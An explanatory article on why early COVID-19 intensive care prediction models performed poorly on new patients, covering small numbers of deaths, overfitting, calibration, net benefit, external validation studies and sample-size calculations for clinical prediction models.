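# Why early COVID-19 intensive care predictions failed: small datasets, changing patients and the reliability of clinical AI

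## Intensive care, prediction models and the first months of COVID-19

In 2020, research groups in many countries built models to forecast the course of severe COVID-19. A typical model used a patient's age, blood results and oxygen readings to estimate a probability, such as that of dying in hospital within 28 days. Several hundred of these models appeared in little more than a year. In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a review they updated until 2022, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) judged most of the models to be at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the data or analysis had probably made them look more accurate than they were. Some of these flaws came from poor methods, but others arose because there were few patients to learn from at first and doctors were still working out how to treat them.

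### Intensive care and its records

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats people whose organs are failing or may soon fail. It has more nurses per patient than an ordinary ward, continuous monitoring, and machines that do part of an organ's work. COVID-19 does much of its worst damage in the lungs, so the most important machine for treating it is the ventilator, which pushes oxygen-enriched air into the lungs, usually through a tube in the windpipe.

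These machines also store what they measure. *The Dutch Data Warehouse, a multicenter and full-admission electronic health records database* (Fleuren, Dam and colleagues, 2021) describes a database that pools more than 200 million data points from the electronic records of critically ill COVID-19 patients in 25 Dutch hospitals. Ventilator settings and readings are the largest group, followed by heart rate and blood pressure. The database also includes laboratory results, drug doses and daily fluid balances. About three quarters of the patients needed a breathing tube, half of those for more than a week, so a single patient's record could be very large.

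The records are extensive but messy. Chronic illnesses often sit in free-text notes, so the Dutch team took them from a national registry instead. Hospitals used different names and units for the same measurement, and staff had to match 67,236 local parameter names to a common vocabulary by hand. Although the dataset has 200 million data points, each patient provides only one outcome for a model that predicts death. Statisticians call a patient who had the predicted outcome an event, and the number of events limits what a model can learn.

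### The decisions that forecasts were meant to help

When patients arrived at hospital, staff had to decide whom to admit and to what kind of bed. Wynants and colleagues describe models meant to help staff sort patients when resources ran short. On the ward, staff had to decide whether and when to start ventilation. For patients already on a ventilator, Fleuren, Tonutti and colleagues wanted predictions to help doctors judge the outlook, decide how intensively to treat patients and allocate resources (*Risk factors for adverse outcomes during mechanical ventilation of 1152 COVID-19 patients*, 2021).

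These uses place different demands on a model. A manager planning next week's beds needs an accurate total and can tolerate errors about individual patients, while a doctor choosing between two patients for one bed needs to know which of them is in more danger.

Choosing a drug is harder because a doctor needs to know how the same patient would fare with it and without it, and a forecast of death under usual care does not include that comparison. Dexamethasone, a steroid that dampens the immune system, may help a patient whose immune response is damaging the lungs but endanger one who has a second infection. *Integrating Expert ODEs into Neural ODEs* (Qian, Zame and colleagues, 2021) presents a model built with this problem in mind (ODEs are ordinary differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time).

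### How a model learns from patients

A prediction model is a rule that turns a patient's measurements into a probability of a stated outcome within a stated time. Logistic regression, the traditional kind in medicine, multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

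The x's are measurements such as age, the b's are their weights and a is the intercept. Training is a search for the values of a and the b's that make the patient outcomes in the dataset most probable. A neural network is trained in a similar way, but it has thousands or millions of weights instead of a dozen and can combine measurements in ways that nobody specified.

Regressions and neural networks are both purely data-driven models, meaning that their form and weights come almost entirely from the patient dataset. Many people use the word "AI" only for the neural network, but a regression with many measurements and few deaths goes wrong in much the same way. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, also count logistic regression as predictive AI. The methods are also close in practice. In the Dutch study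 of ventilated patients, researchers trained a logistic regression, a decision tree and XGBoost (an algorithm that adds up many small decision trees) on the same records, and XGBoost performed best.

The "almost" in the definition matters because people still choose which measurements the model uses. In that study, three intensive care clinicians reviewed the list of measurements and added to it, but the model learned from the data how much weight to give each one. A hybrid model uses more knowledge from outside the data. Qian and colleagues started from pharmacological equations for how dexamethasone passes from the blood into the lungs and how its level there falls, and used neural networks for the parts of the patient's condition that the equations leave out.

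### Ranking, calibration and net benefit

A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still estimate those risks badly. For example, if two of ten patients die within 28 days, a model could rank both above the eight survivors but give every patient twice the correct risk.

| Patients | Accurate risk | Model's risk | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 90% | 1 |
| B | 40% | 80% | 1 |
| C to G (five patients) | 20% each | 40% each | 0 |
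| H to J (three patients) | 5% each | 10% each | 0 |

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher risks to the patients who have the outcome. The C statistic, also known as the AUC or AUROC, measures it by pairing each patient who died with each who survived and calculating the share of pairs in which the patient who died had the higher risk. Here that is true of all 2 × 8 = 16 pairs, so the C statistic is 1, a perfect score. Guessing would give 0.5. The doubling does not affect the C statistic, which depends only on the order of the risks.

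Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The model's risks add up to four deaths but only two occurred, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.5, where 1 is ideal. The calibration intercept measures the same error. It is the amount that must be added to every patient's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of dying) to make the predicted number of deaths match the observed number. Its ideal value is 0. Here it is about −1.4, which is negative because the model overestimates risk.

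A third measure, the calibration slope, describes the spread of the predicted risks. A slope below 1 means that high risks are too high and low risks too low. This is typical of overfitting, in which a model has learned chance patterns in its training patients that do not recur in new ones. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) shows why one calibration figure is not enough, using a model of death after a heart attack that was trained on 2,188 patients and tested on 38,642 others. Its observed-to-expected ratio was 1.01, close to perfect, but its slope was 0.72 because it overestimated risk for patients with predicted risks above about 20%. Ten patients are far too few for this kind of check. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration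 curve, which plots observed frequency against predicted risk.

Net benefit measures whether acting on the model's risks does more good than harm. It needs a risk threshold above which doctors would act. Suppose the action is a move to a closely monitored bed, and doctors would accept two needless moves for every move of a patient who would otherwise have died. That puts the threshold t at one in three, and a needless move counts half as much as a useful one. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare the calculation to net profit, with needless actions as the expense:

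net benefit = (true positives / patients) − (false positives / patients) × t / (1 − t)

The doubled risks put seven patients over the threshold, two who died and five who did not. The net benefit is 2/10 − 5/10 × 1/2 = −0.05. Moving nobody has a net benefit of 0, so this model is worse than no model, despite its perfect C statistic. The accurate risks would have put only A and B over the threshold, for a net benefit of 0.2, the highest possible when two patients in ten die. Using the threshold also means assuming that the action helps the people who receive it, which the calculation does not test.

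Errors of this size happen with real models. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and McLernon's group describes a test of two British heart-disease models on two million patients. The models had almost identical C statistics, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham score. But the Framingham version overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2. In a full hospital, a similar excess would have taken beds from other patients.

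Recalibration can often correct miscalibration. It keeps a model's predictors and adjusts the intercept, or the intercept and slope, to fit new data from local patients whose outcomes are already known. It cannot improve poor discrimination because it leaves patients in the same order of predicted risk.

### Testing on old patients and new ones

All of these scores depend on which patients a researcher uses to compute them. The easiest choice is the training patients, but this makes the model look better than it is. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. They drew samples of 200 to 10,000 from the records of 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died. On each sample they trained a regression with four real predictors and ten columns of noise. A model trained on all the patients had a C statistic of 0.815. For models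 trained on small samples, the C statistic on the training patients ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was too high on average.

Internal validation corrects for this using patients from the same population. Many teams test on a random 30% of their patients, but Collins and colleagues advise against this for small datasets. With 200 patients, the test set would have only 60, of whom about nine would have died at the trauma study's death rate. Cross-validation wastes less data. It divides the patients into, say, five groups, trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until every group has been used for testing.

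Bootstrapping is the other common method. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original patients, with repeats allowed, and trains a new model on it by the same steps. That model will score better on its own sample than on the original patients. The average gap over several hundred rounds estimates how much the original model's score overstates its performance, and the researcher subtracts this gap from that score.

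External validation applies the finished model, without changing its weights, to patients from another place or a later time. Performance often drops, since the new patients may be older or sicker, and their hospital may treat them or measure things differently. Cross-validation can partly serve the same purpose if the data span many sites. The study that developed the ISARIC 4C model, which estimates the risk of deterioration in adults with COVID-19, had 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK. It held out one region at a time, and the C statistic stayed between 0.75 and 0.77.

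How much external validation a new model needs is disputed. Some journals refuse to publish a model without it. Collins and colleagues call that policy misinformed because it encourages token tests on small, convenient samples. They also object that a model developed on a large, representative dataset with proper internal validation may not need an immediate external test. Early COVID-19 models rarely met those conditions. Riley and colleagues add that a model is never completely validated, because its performance can differ between settings and decline as care improves.

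### From Wuhan to the second wave

- Early December 2019: the outbreak begins in Hubei province, China.
- Late January 2020: doctors in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei, publish the first descriptions of groups of hospital patients.
- 20 February 2020: the first patient in the Dutch Data Warehouse enters intensive care.
- March and April 2020: the first wave fills hospitals across much of Europe and peaks in the Netherlands. Wynants and colleagues publish the first version of their review on 7 April.
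- June 2020: RECOVERY, a large randomised trial in British hospitals, reports that dexamethasone reduces deaths among patients on oxygen or a ventilator.
- From September 2020: the second wave. The Dutch study of ventilated patients draws its line at 1 September, with 883 patients before it and 269 after.

Modellers using the Dutch data had few patients to work with. By the first peak in April 2020, according to Qian and colleagues, the hospitals in the database had admitted 607 patients to intensive care. By March 2021 the total had reached 3,464, of whom 2,097 met the criteria for their study. Even the full database is small for machine learning, where tens or hundreds of thousands of examples are common.

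The number of deaths was smaller still. Among the 2,900 patients with a known outcome, 707 (24.4%) died in intensive care. At that rate, 607 admissions would yield about 150 deaths, and in April some of those patients were still in intensive care, with their outcomes unknown.

Nobody could have trained a model on all 607 in April 2020, because the collaboration began only in March and hospitals took from less than a month to six months to approve the sharing and extract the data. Of the 81 Dutch hospitals with an intensive care unit, 66 joined. By the time the team described the database in 2021, 35 had shared data and the team had finished processing 25. Dutch intensive care units had many more patients that April than any one research group could study. Data were scarce partly because the disease was new and partly because bringing hospital records together takes time.

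## How the early models performed on new patients

Teams published models despite the shortage of data, and other groups soon began testing them on their own patients. A model can fail such a test in several ways. It may rank patients by risk no better than one simple measurement, such as age. It may rank them well but predict the wrong risks, such as a 40% chance of dying for a patient whose real chance is 10%, although recalibration can often correct this. Or it may not improve decisions, because doctors who follow it do no more good than they would with a simpler rule.

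### The BMJ review and its ratings

The widest survey of the models is the review by Wynants and colleagues in *The BMJ*, a medical journal. Its final version covers research up to February 2021 and includes 606 entries on prognosis, made up of 381 new models and 225 tests of existing models on other patients. The reviewers rated 545 entries (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk.

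The reviewers used PROBAST, a checklist covering four areas of a study: its patients, predictors, outcome and statistical analysis. A high risk of bias in any one area is enough for a high overall rating. The analysis was rated high risk in 530 entries, the choice of patients in 107, the outcome in 106 and the predictors in 27. In 151 entries the analysis was the only area not rated low risk, and the reviewers thought that better statistics could have avoided the problem. That seems too optimistic for some of these entries, because the most common fault in the analysis was too few patients (408 entries), and a single hospital in March 2020 could not have found more. Other faults were in the methods. Researchers had not properly allowed for overfitting in 250 entries and had mishandled missing data in 290, and only 156 entries included a calibration plot.

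A high risk-of-bias rating does not measure how far a model's score will fall on new patients, or mean that the model ranks patients badly. The Xie model, a four-variable model from China named after its first author, held up well in a sound external test even though its development study did not earn a low rating. Wynants and colleagues list it among eight models with adequate performance. A low rating also does not mean that a model is ready for use. The Qcovid models, which estimate the risk of hospital admission and death from COVID-19 for the general UK population, had low ratings but underestimated the risk for the people in most danger until researchers recalibrated them.

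Among the 29 entries at low risk of bias, C statistics ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 in development studies and from 0.56 to 0.78 in external validations. The two ranges mostly describe different models, so the gap between them is a poor measure of how much a model's performance falls on new patients. Four of the seven development entries are the Qcovid models, which rank risk across a whole population, from healthy young adults to the very old. That is easier than ranking people who are all ill enough to be in hospital. The 22 validations all come from one study of 411 patients at one London hospital.

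### Age and oxygen saturation as rivals

For that London study, *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (2020), Gupta, Marks and colleagues rebuilt 22 models from their published descriptions and applied them to adults admitted to University College Hospital with COVID-19 between February and April 2020. Of the 411 patients, 115 died and 180 deteriorated, which the team defined as dying or starting breathing support stronger than ordinary oxygen. Seventeen of the models were specific to COVID-19. The other five were older and included NEWS2, a warning score that British hospital staff calculate from bedside readings such as pulse and breathing rate.

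The team also tested how well each of five measurements, chosen in advance, ranked the patients on its own. Age was the best predictor of death, with a C statistic of 0.76. This means that if you paired a patient who died with one who survived, the one who died would be older about three times out of four. Oxygen saturation, which a finger clip can measure, was the best predictor of deterioration, also with a C statistic of 0.76.

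Seventeen of the 22 models scored lower than the matching single measurement. The best two, NEWS2 and a British model by Carr and others, reached a C statistic of 0.78 for deterioration. No model of death did better than age alone. Most of the C statistics could be off by about 0.05 in either direction, so these small differences don't show that age is a better guide than a pneumonia score that reached 0.75. But the extra measurements added almost no accuracy. The lowest scores were 0.56, for a Chinese model of deterioration, and 0.58, for a model from Wuhan that used three blood tests, both little better than guessing.

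Oxygen saturation may have had an unfair advantage as a predictor, because doctors start breathing support partly in response to low saturation. The measurement therefore helps to bring about the outcome it predicts. The comparison between age and the models that predicted death does not have this problem.

Some models did better in Spain. *Validity of prognostic models of critical COVID-19 is variable* (2023) reports tests on two groups of Spanish hospital patients, 1,753 from a private network and 1,104 from the public system in Catalonia. Four models ranked the patients well and were well calibrated. All four predicted death, and their predictors included age and oxygen saturation, the two measurements that had done well on their own in London.

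### Wrong risks in other countries

Only nine of the 22 models in the London test produced probabilities; the rest gave point scores. All nine showed poor calibration when Gupta and colleagues plotted predicted against observed risk, though Carr's model came fairly close, with a slope of 1.04 and risks that were somewhat too low. The worst had a calibration intercept of −4.26. Correcting this would require dividing every patient's predicted odds by about 70, which turns a predicted risk of 90% into one of 11%. Part of that error came from testing the model against a different outcome. Its developers had set out to predict "severe" COVID-19, defined by signs such as fast breathing or low oxygen, whereas the London team counted breathing support or death, which fewer patients reach.

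Testing a model at a single hospital cannot show how much its errors vary from place to place. In *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022) therefore gathered the records of 46,914 hospital patients from 18 countries, including the London patients, and divided them into 27 groups by hospital, cohort or country. They left out models whose developers had used unsuitable patients and tested eight others, all of which predicted death. For each model they calculated its average performance across the groups and a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result for a new hospital or country would probably fall. This differs from a confidence interval, which shows how precisely researchers know the average. The table gives the four models that ranked patients best, with prediction intervals in brackets.

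| Model | C statistic in its own paper's validation | Average C statistic in 18-country test | Observed-to-expected deaths | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score (UK) | 0.77 | 0.80 (0.72 to 0.86) | 0.71 (0.21 to 2.39) | 1.22 |
| Wang clinical model (China) | 0.83 | 0.77 (0.63 to 0.87) | 0.65 (0.23 to 1.89) | 0.50 |
| Xie model (China) | 0.98 | 0.75 (0.58 to 0.86) | 0.96 (0.21 to 4.28) | 0.45 |
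| Hu model (China) | 0.88 | 0.74 (0.41 to 0.92) | 0.61 (0.15 to 2.48) | 0.32 |

The Xie model's average ratio of observed to expected deaths is 0.96, close to the ideal of 1. But its prediction interval runs from 0.21 to 4.28, so where the model predicts 100 deaths, a new hospital could plausibly see anywhere from 21 to 428. The average is close to 1 because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. The interval is wide partly because only nine groups had the measurements the model needs. Most of the remaining width probably reflects real differences between places. About 4% of patients died in the Brazilian hospital and 47% in a Chinese one, and no model with a fixed intercept could suit both.

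The slopes show that every model except the 4C Mortality Score also gave risks that were too extreme. If a model had a slope of 0.32, like the Hu model, and no other fault, a patient given a 10% risk would really have a risk of about 33%, and a patient given 90% would really have a risk of about 67%. A doctor relying on the model would be too relaxed about the first patient and too pessimistic about the second. The 4C Mortality Score was developed from the records of more than 35,000 British patients, and its risks were if anything slightly too moderate.

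The drop in C statistics also suggests that some of the original papers may have overestimated their models' accuracy. The Wang model's original validation included 44 patients, 14 of whom died. The Xie model had a C statistic of 0.98 in its own paper, which would be extraordinary for any forecast of death, but it averaged 0.75 in the wider test. The 4C score, however, performed as well in other countries as in the UK, where it was developed. De Jong and colleagues thought it and the Wang model were the most promising of the eight, but only if hospitals first adjusted the intercept and slope to their own patients. They could test the 4C score in just six of the 27 patient groups, because the others lacked one or more of its measurements.

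In *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* (2024), Damen, Arshi and colleagues tested four models on 11,338 hospital patients in nine low- and middle-income countries, eight in Africa plus India. The models were good at ranking patients by risk, with C statistics from 0.76 to 0.84 for death and 0.74 for admission to intensive care. The model by Zhang and others had the highest C statistic but the worst calibration, with 4.36 times as many patients dying as it predicted. Its developers had trained it on 769 Chinese patients, only 30 of whom died. The death rate in the new data was about twice as high, even though the patients were much younger, with a median age of 43 against 61.

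### What a doctor could have done with them

Net benefit takes both ranking and calibration into account. Gupta and colleagues calculated it for risk thresholds from 0 to 50%, after recalibrating every model to the London patients, along with age and oxygen saturation as single predictors. Recalibration made the comparison fair but more lenient than real use, since a hospital that took a model straight from a journal in April 2020 would have used the uncorrected risks.

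At the higher thresholds, every model did better than treating all patients as high-risk, so the models could have helped a hospital that knew nothing else about its patients. But no model was consistently better than age alone (for death) or oxygen saturation alone (for deterioration), and staff know both before any blood results come back. Gupta and colleagues did not compare the models with doctors' own judgement. Doctors consider age, oxygen readings and other information, so their judgement was probably harder to beat than either measure alone.

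Many models needed information that hospitals did not have. In London, doctors had measured lactate dehydrogenase, a marker of tissue damage, in only 45% of patients, and D-dimer, a marker of clotting, in only 37%. Researchers can fill such gaps with statistical estimates, but this is hard to do at the bedside. *Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Galanter, Rodríguez-Fernández et al., 2021) therefore left the gaps unfilled when testing eight Chinese models at a hospital in Chicago. On average, the models could not make a prediction for 27% of patients.

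The problem was much worse in poorer countries. Damen and colleagues started with 144 models that were suitable in principle. They excluded 35 because of flaws in how the developers had chosen patients or predictors, and 11 because the papers did not describe the model fully and the researchers did not supply the details on request. They excluded another 94 because the records lacked measurements the models needed, such as blood tests and scans.

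### Patients already in intensive care

Wynants and colleagues found few models that suited patients already in intensive care. Ranking these patients by risk is harder than ranking those on the ward, whatever the quality of the model. Patients with milder disease stay on the ward, and so do many of the oldest and frailest, whom doctors judge unlikely to survive weeks on a ventilator. The patients who reach intensive care therefore resemble each other more, and most of those at the highest and lowest risk, who are easiest to rank, are not among them.

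Age, for example, separates patients less well when most of them are of similar age. In the London hospital group, the middle half of patients were between 53 and 79 years old. In a group of 551 intensive care patients from the Meuse-Rhine region, where the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany meet, the mean age was 65 with a standard deviation of 11. If those ages followed a bell curve, the middle half would lie between about 58 and 73.

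In *Predicting COVID-19 prognosis in the ICU remained challenging*, Meijs, van Kuijk and colleagues (2022) tested nine models on this group, which came from seven units in the first wave. Of these patients, 196 (36%) died in intensive care. Three models shared the highest C statistic, 0.70: the 4C Mortality Score, a Spanish score called SEIMC, and the Wang clinical model, which uses only age, high blood pressure and heart disease. Two models from the Zhang group had the lowest, 0.53, which is close to guessing, although one of them had reached 0.70 on the London patients. Meijs and colleagues caution against comparing such figures directly, because a drop from ward to intensive care partly reflects how much harder prediction is in intensive care.

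In the calibration results from the same units, the predicted death rates were within nine percentage points of the real ones when averaged over the three countries. For the 4C score, the average gap was only one point, but its confidence interval ran from 19 points too low to 17 points too high. The gap also varied by country, so a unit could not have relied on the average.

In Manchester, Bate, Stokes and colleagues (2024) tried to test every published model that predicted ventilation or death for COVID-19 patients in intensive care. In *External Validation of Prognostic Models in Critical Care*, they report finding 13 articles and using the records of 349 patients admitted to one unit over two years. Five articles gave too little information to rebuild the model, and three more used measurements that the unit did not routinely take. Of the five remaining models, three were close to guessing,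 with C statistics between 0.48 and 0.61. One kept its modest published performance (0.67 and 0.69). The last scored 0.79 among patients admitted before dexamethasone became standard treatment and 0.60 among all patients.

That pattern should be read cautiously, because only 55 of the 349 patients came from the early period. *External validation of a prediction model for CPAP failure in COVID-19 patients*, an earlier letter from the same unit by Stokes, Goh and colleagues (2022), tested a model that uses blood markers to predict when CPAP, a tight-fitting mask that keeps the airways open, will not be enough. The model's C statistic was 0.84 among early patients and 0.61 among all patients. But there were only 32 early patients, and the mask had worked for just eight of them, so a few different outcomes among those eight would have changed the result noticeably. Changes in treatment between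 waves and chance may each explain some of the decline.

The 4C score also did better in a Montreal unit than in the Meuse-Rhine units, with a C statistic of 0.76 among 429 COVID-19 patients.

### The older severity scores

Before COVID-19 models existed, intensive care units already had forecasts from general severity scores. They used these scores mostly to judge a unit's care by comparing its actual deaths with the number expected. The most common score, APACHE II, dates from 1985 and combines age and chronic illness with a dozen physiological measurements. According to *Validation of the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation*, changes in practice since then have created a gap between predicted and actual deaths. SOFA, another standard score, grades how badly each of six organ systems is failing.

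These scores were weak predictors, and the models built for COVID-19 were at best slightly better. In the Meuse-Rhine units, APACHE II scored 0.65 and SOFA 0.62, against 0.70 for the best COVID-19 models, and the confidence intervals overlapped. CURB-65, a five-component pneumonia score from 2003, reached 0.68. The order was the same in Montreal, where APACHE II scored 0.72 and SOFA 0.71, against 0.76 for the 4C score.

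The older scores also predicted absolute risk poorly. Endo, Ohbe and colleagues (2021), in *Conventional risk prediction models fail to accurately predict mortality risk among patients*, applied four of them to 444 COVID-19 patients in 40 Japanese units. APACHE II predicted that 30% would die in hospital, but 15.5% did. SAPS II and APACHE III-j were wrong by almost as much. An earlier British report they cite found that APACHE II predicted too few deaths. The British patients had similar scores to the Japanese patients but died at more than twice the rate. *Comparison of mortality risk evaluation tools efficacy in critically ill COVID-19 patients* describes another unit where APACHE II ranked patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.77, but deaths were several times higher than expected. The same score can evidently correspond to very different risks in different hospitals, even among patients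 with the same disease.

The fourth score in the Japanese study suggests that local adjustment can correct much of a score's error in the overall level of risk. Researchers had recently adapted APACHE III-j to Japanese intensive care, and Endo's team refitted that version to patients from 2019. None of those patients had COVID-19, but the adapted score still came much closer to the actual number of deaths, with an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.15, compared with 0.55 for the original. It was barely better at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived, as its C statistic rose only from 0.71 to 0.72.

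### Regression and machine learning

Most of the models that failed were ordinary regressions, so this record is not mainly one of machine learning failing. In the London test, 13 of the 22 models were point scores, which staff can add up by hand, and the other nine were logistic regressions. Only the Wuhan model with three blood tests came from a machine-learning method. All eight models in the 18-country test came from regression, and the developers of two had rounded the weights to make scores. Meijs and colleagues excluded machine-learning studies from the start.

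In the Chicago test, Galanter and colleagues used the first 309 of their 516 patients to train their own models and kept the other 207, of whom 21 died, for testing. They also tested the eight Chinese models, which were seven logistic regressions and the Wuhan blood-test model. They expected these to do badly because of the distance, the different population and the later date. Three did well. One that used only age, lactate dehydrogenase and C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) had a C statistic of 0.89, and the Xie model and a ten-variable model both reached 0.84. Others did much worse than in their original papers. A regression on two blood tests and the share of lymphocytes among the white blood cells fell from 0.99 to 0.72, and the Zhang regression, which later did badly in the Meuse-Rhine units, fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

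The hospital's own model for predicting death was a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. It scored 0.98 on its training patients and 0.84 on the later ones. The first score is weak evidence of accuracy, because a flexible model can nearly memorise 309 patients. On the later patients, the forest did about as well as the better regressions from China, so it neither failed nor clearly beat them. Each model could be scored only on the 141 to 165 test patients who had the right blood tests, so luck may partly explain the results of the best three. The team measured only how well the models ranked patients by risk, not whether the risks predicted by the imported models were accurate.

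Almost none of this evidence comes from neural networks. Of the 41 papers that Galanter and colleagues considered, two used them, both on 398 British patients, and neither described its network fully enough for the Chicago team to run it. Other types of model had the same problem. Wynants and colleagues found no usable equation for 262 of the 381 new models in their review, although some of those came with a web calculator or a chart. Outsiders could therefore test only models whose developers had published enough detail, and these were mostly simple. The results show that a regression can fail badly on new patients, but not whether more complex models would have done better or worse.

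## Too few deaths to learn from

The typical COVID-19 model had very few deaths to learn from. In the review by Wynants and colleagues, the median model for people with the disease had 397 training patients, of whom 71 had the predicted event. The 13 models for the general population had a median of more than 1.6 million people and 1,867 events. The reviewers judged the sample too small in 69% of the entries about patients, but in only one of the 13 about the general population.

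### How a model learns chance patterns

Suppose a hospital has 397 COVID-19 patients, 71 of whom die. Suppose also that 30% of such patients arrive with a headache, and that headaches have nothing to do with survival. The share with a headache will still differ between those who died and those who survived, because 71 people are a small sample. A gap of ten percentage points or more will occur by chance about one time in ten. If doctors recorded 20 symptoms like this, they should expect about two such gaps.

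A regression cannot distinguish a chance difference between patients from a real one, because training finds the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. If 40% of the patients who died had a headache and 30% of the survivors did, the best-fitting weight multiplies the odds of dying by about 1.6 for a patient with a headache, even if the difference arose by chance. Each added measurement gives the model another chance difference to fit, so its score on the training patients rises even when the measurement is useless.

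The chance gap disappears in the next 397 patients, but the model still has the weight. It therefore overestimates the risk for patients who happen to have several of the meaningless symptoms and underestimates it for patients who have none. This is why an overfitted model has a calibration slope below 1. The useless weights also make the model rank patients less accurately, which lowers the C statistic.

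Keeping only the predictors that did best in the same data does not prevent overfitting. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020) point out in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* that overfitting depends on every parameter a team considered, including the ones it dropped. A parameter is a weight that training has to estimate. A team that screens 40 blood tests and publishes a model with four of them has considered 40 parameters. Some measurements need more than one parameter. A category with three levels needs two, and age needs at least two if its effect follows a curve.

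### Why deaths count for more than patients or readings

In the headache example, the gap between the patients who died and the survivors has a standard error of about six percentage points, mostly because there were only 71 deaths. Ten times as many survivors would reduce the error by only 8%, whereas twice as many deaths would reduce it by 23%. Statisticians therefore often treat the size of the smaller group, usually the patients who had the event, as the effective size of the dataset.

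Hohl, Froeschl and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling of a triage scoring tool for SARS-COV-2 PCR testing*, used 2020 data from a Munich testing centre to build a score for deciding which health workers to test first when tests were scarce. Only 121 of their 4,197 test results were positive. Five of the positive results and 11 of the negative ones came from people with abdominal pain, which gave an odds ratio of 17.6 (confidence interval 6 to 52). Once the team allowed for other symptoms and exposures, the ratio fell to 7.4 and the interval ran from 0.85 to 64, so the data could not show whether the pain mattered. Abdominal pain still received four points in the final score, as many as fever and more than a cough.

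Intensive care monitors produce readings every hour or more often, but extra readings do not add deaths to the dataset. A patient who has 500 hourly readings and then dies contributes 500 rows and one death. The rows resemble each other because they come from the same patient, and they all have the same outcome, so a flexible model can learn to recognise that patient. If some of the rows go into the training set and others into the test set, the model will then appear to predict the death. Frequent readings are still useful because they give a steadier picture of a patient's condition and show whether it is improving.

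*Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* (2026) used repeated blood gas measurements but based its sample size on patients rather than readings. Of its 108 patients, 71 had the predicted outcome, which matches the number of events for the median COVID-19 model. Here, though, the 37 patients without the outcome were the smaller group. The simplest model had 16 candidate predictors, or 2.3 patients from the smaller group per predictor. That model needed about 935 patients, and the researchers treated their results as exploratory.

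### Calculating how many patients a model needs

For decades the usual rule was ten events for each parameter, which would allow the typical COVID-19 model seven parameters. According to the 2020 guide by Riley and colleagues, the rule comes mainly from 1990s simulations that looked at the accuracy of the weights more than that of the predicted risks.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, proposed three criteria to replace it:

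- Correcting for overfitting should shrink the model's weights by no more than 10%.
- The share of variation in outcomes that the model appears to explain should be at most five percentage points above the true share.
- The data should pin down the overall death rate to within five percentage points.

The 2020 guide adds a fourth criterion, that the average error in patients' predicted risks should be no more than five percentage points. Each criterion gives a sample size, and the study needs at least the largest of these.

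The first criterion usually demands the most patients. It relies on an estimate of how much of a model's fit is luck. The likelihood ratio statistic, LR, measures how much better the model fits its training patients than a model that gives everyone the same risk. A useless parameter raises LR by about 1 on average, so if a model has p parameters, luck accounts for about p of its LR. The rest, as a share of the total, is

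S = 1 − p / LR

S is the shrinkage factor, the number by which to multiply every weight so that the risks are no longer too extreme. It is also roughly the calibration slope to expect in new patients. LR itself grows with the number of patients, n, and with the strength of the predictors. Riley and colleagues measure that strength with the Cox-Snell R², a version of the share of variation explained. In the training data,

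LR = −n ln(1 − R² / S)

Here R² is the value expected in new patients, and dividing it by S gives the higher value that an overfitted model shows on its own data. Putting the second equation into the first and solving for n gives

n = p / [(S − 1) ln(1 − R² / S)]

The Cox-Snell R² has a maximum below 1 that depends on how common the event is. For 71 deaths among 397 patients, the maximum is 0.609. Dividing R² by its maximum gives the Nagelkerke R², which runs from 0 to 1. Nobody could know the right value in advance for a new disease, but 0.15 is a cautious choice, and the 2020 guide uses it in an example about pre-eclampsia. It makes R² equal to 0.15 × 0.609 = 0.0914. With S at 0.9, the number of patients needed for each parameter is

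1 / [(0.9 − 1) × ln(1 − 0.0914 / 0.9)] ≈ 93

The 397 patients therefore support about four parameters, with 17 deaths for each. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* uses the same assumption and gives 898 patients for ten predictors when 20% of patients have the outcome, which is almost the same ratio, at about 18 patients with the outcome per predictor.

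Models with stronger predictors need fewer patients, because a strong pattern is easier to tell from noise. The table shows how this changes the formula's result for the typical dataset. The C statistics are rough conversions that assume risk scores follow a bell curve both in patients who die and in those who survive.

| Nagelkerke R² | Approximate C statistic | Patients per parameter | Parameters that 397 patients support |
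|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.66 | 180 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 0.72 | 93 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 0.81 | 44 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 24 | 16 |

A team planning a new model could misuse the bottom row by citing a high C statistic from the BMJ review, where a quarter were 0.89 or higher, to justify a small sample. But many of those figures were high because of overfitting, the error that the calculation is meant to prevent. The top two rows are more realistic for patients already in intensive care, where the best models in the Meuse-Rhine units reached only 0.70.

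A model limited to four parameters can include age as a curve, oxygen saturation and one blood test. This limit may partly explain why so few models in the London test improved on age or oxygen saturation alone.

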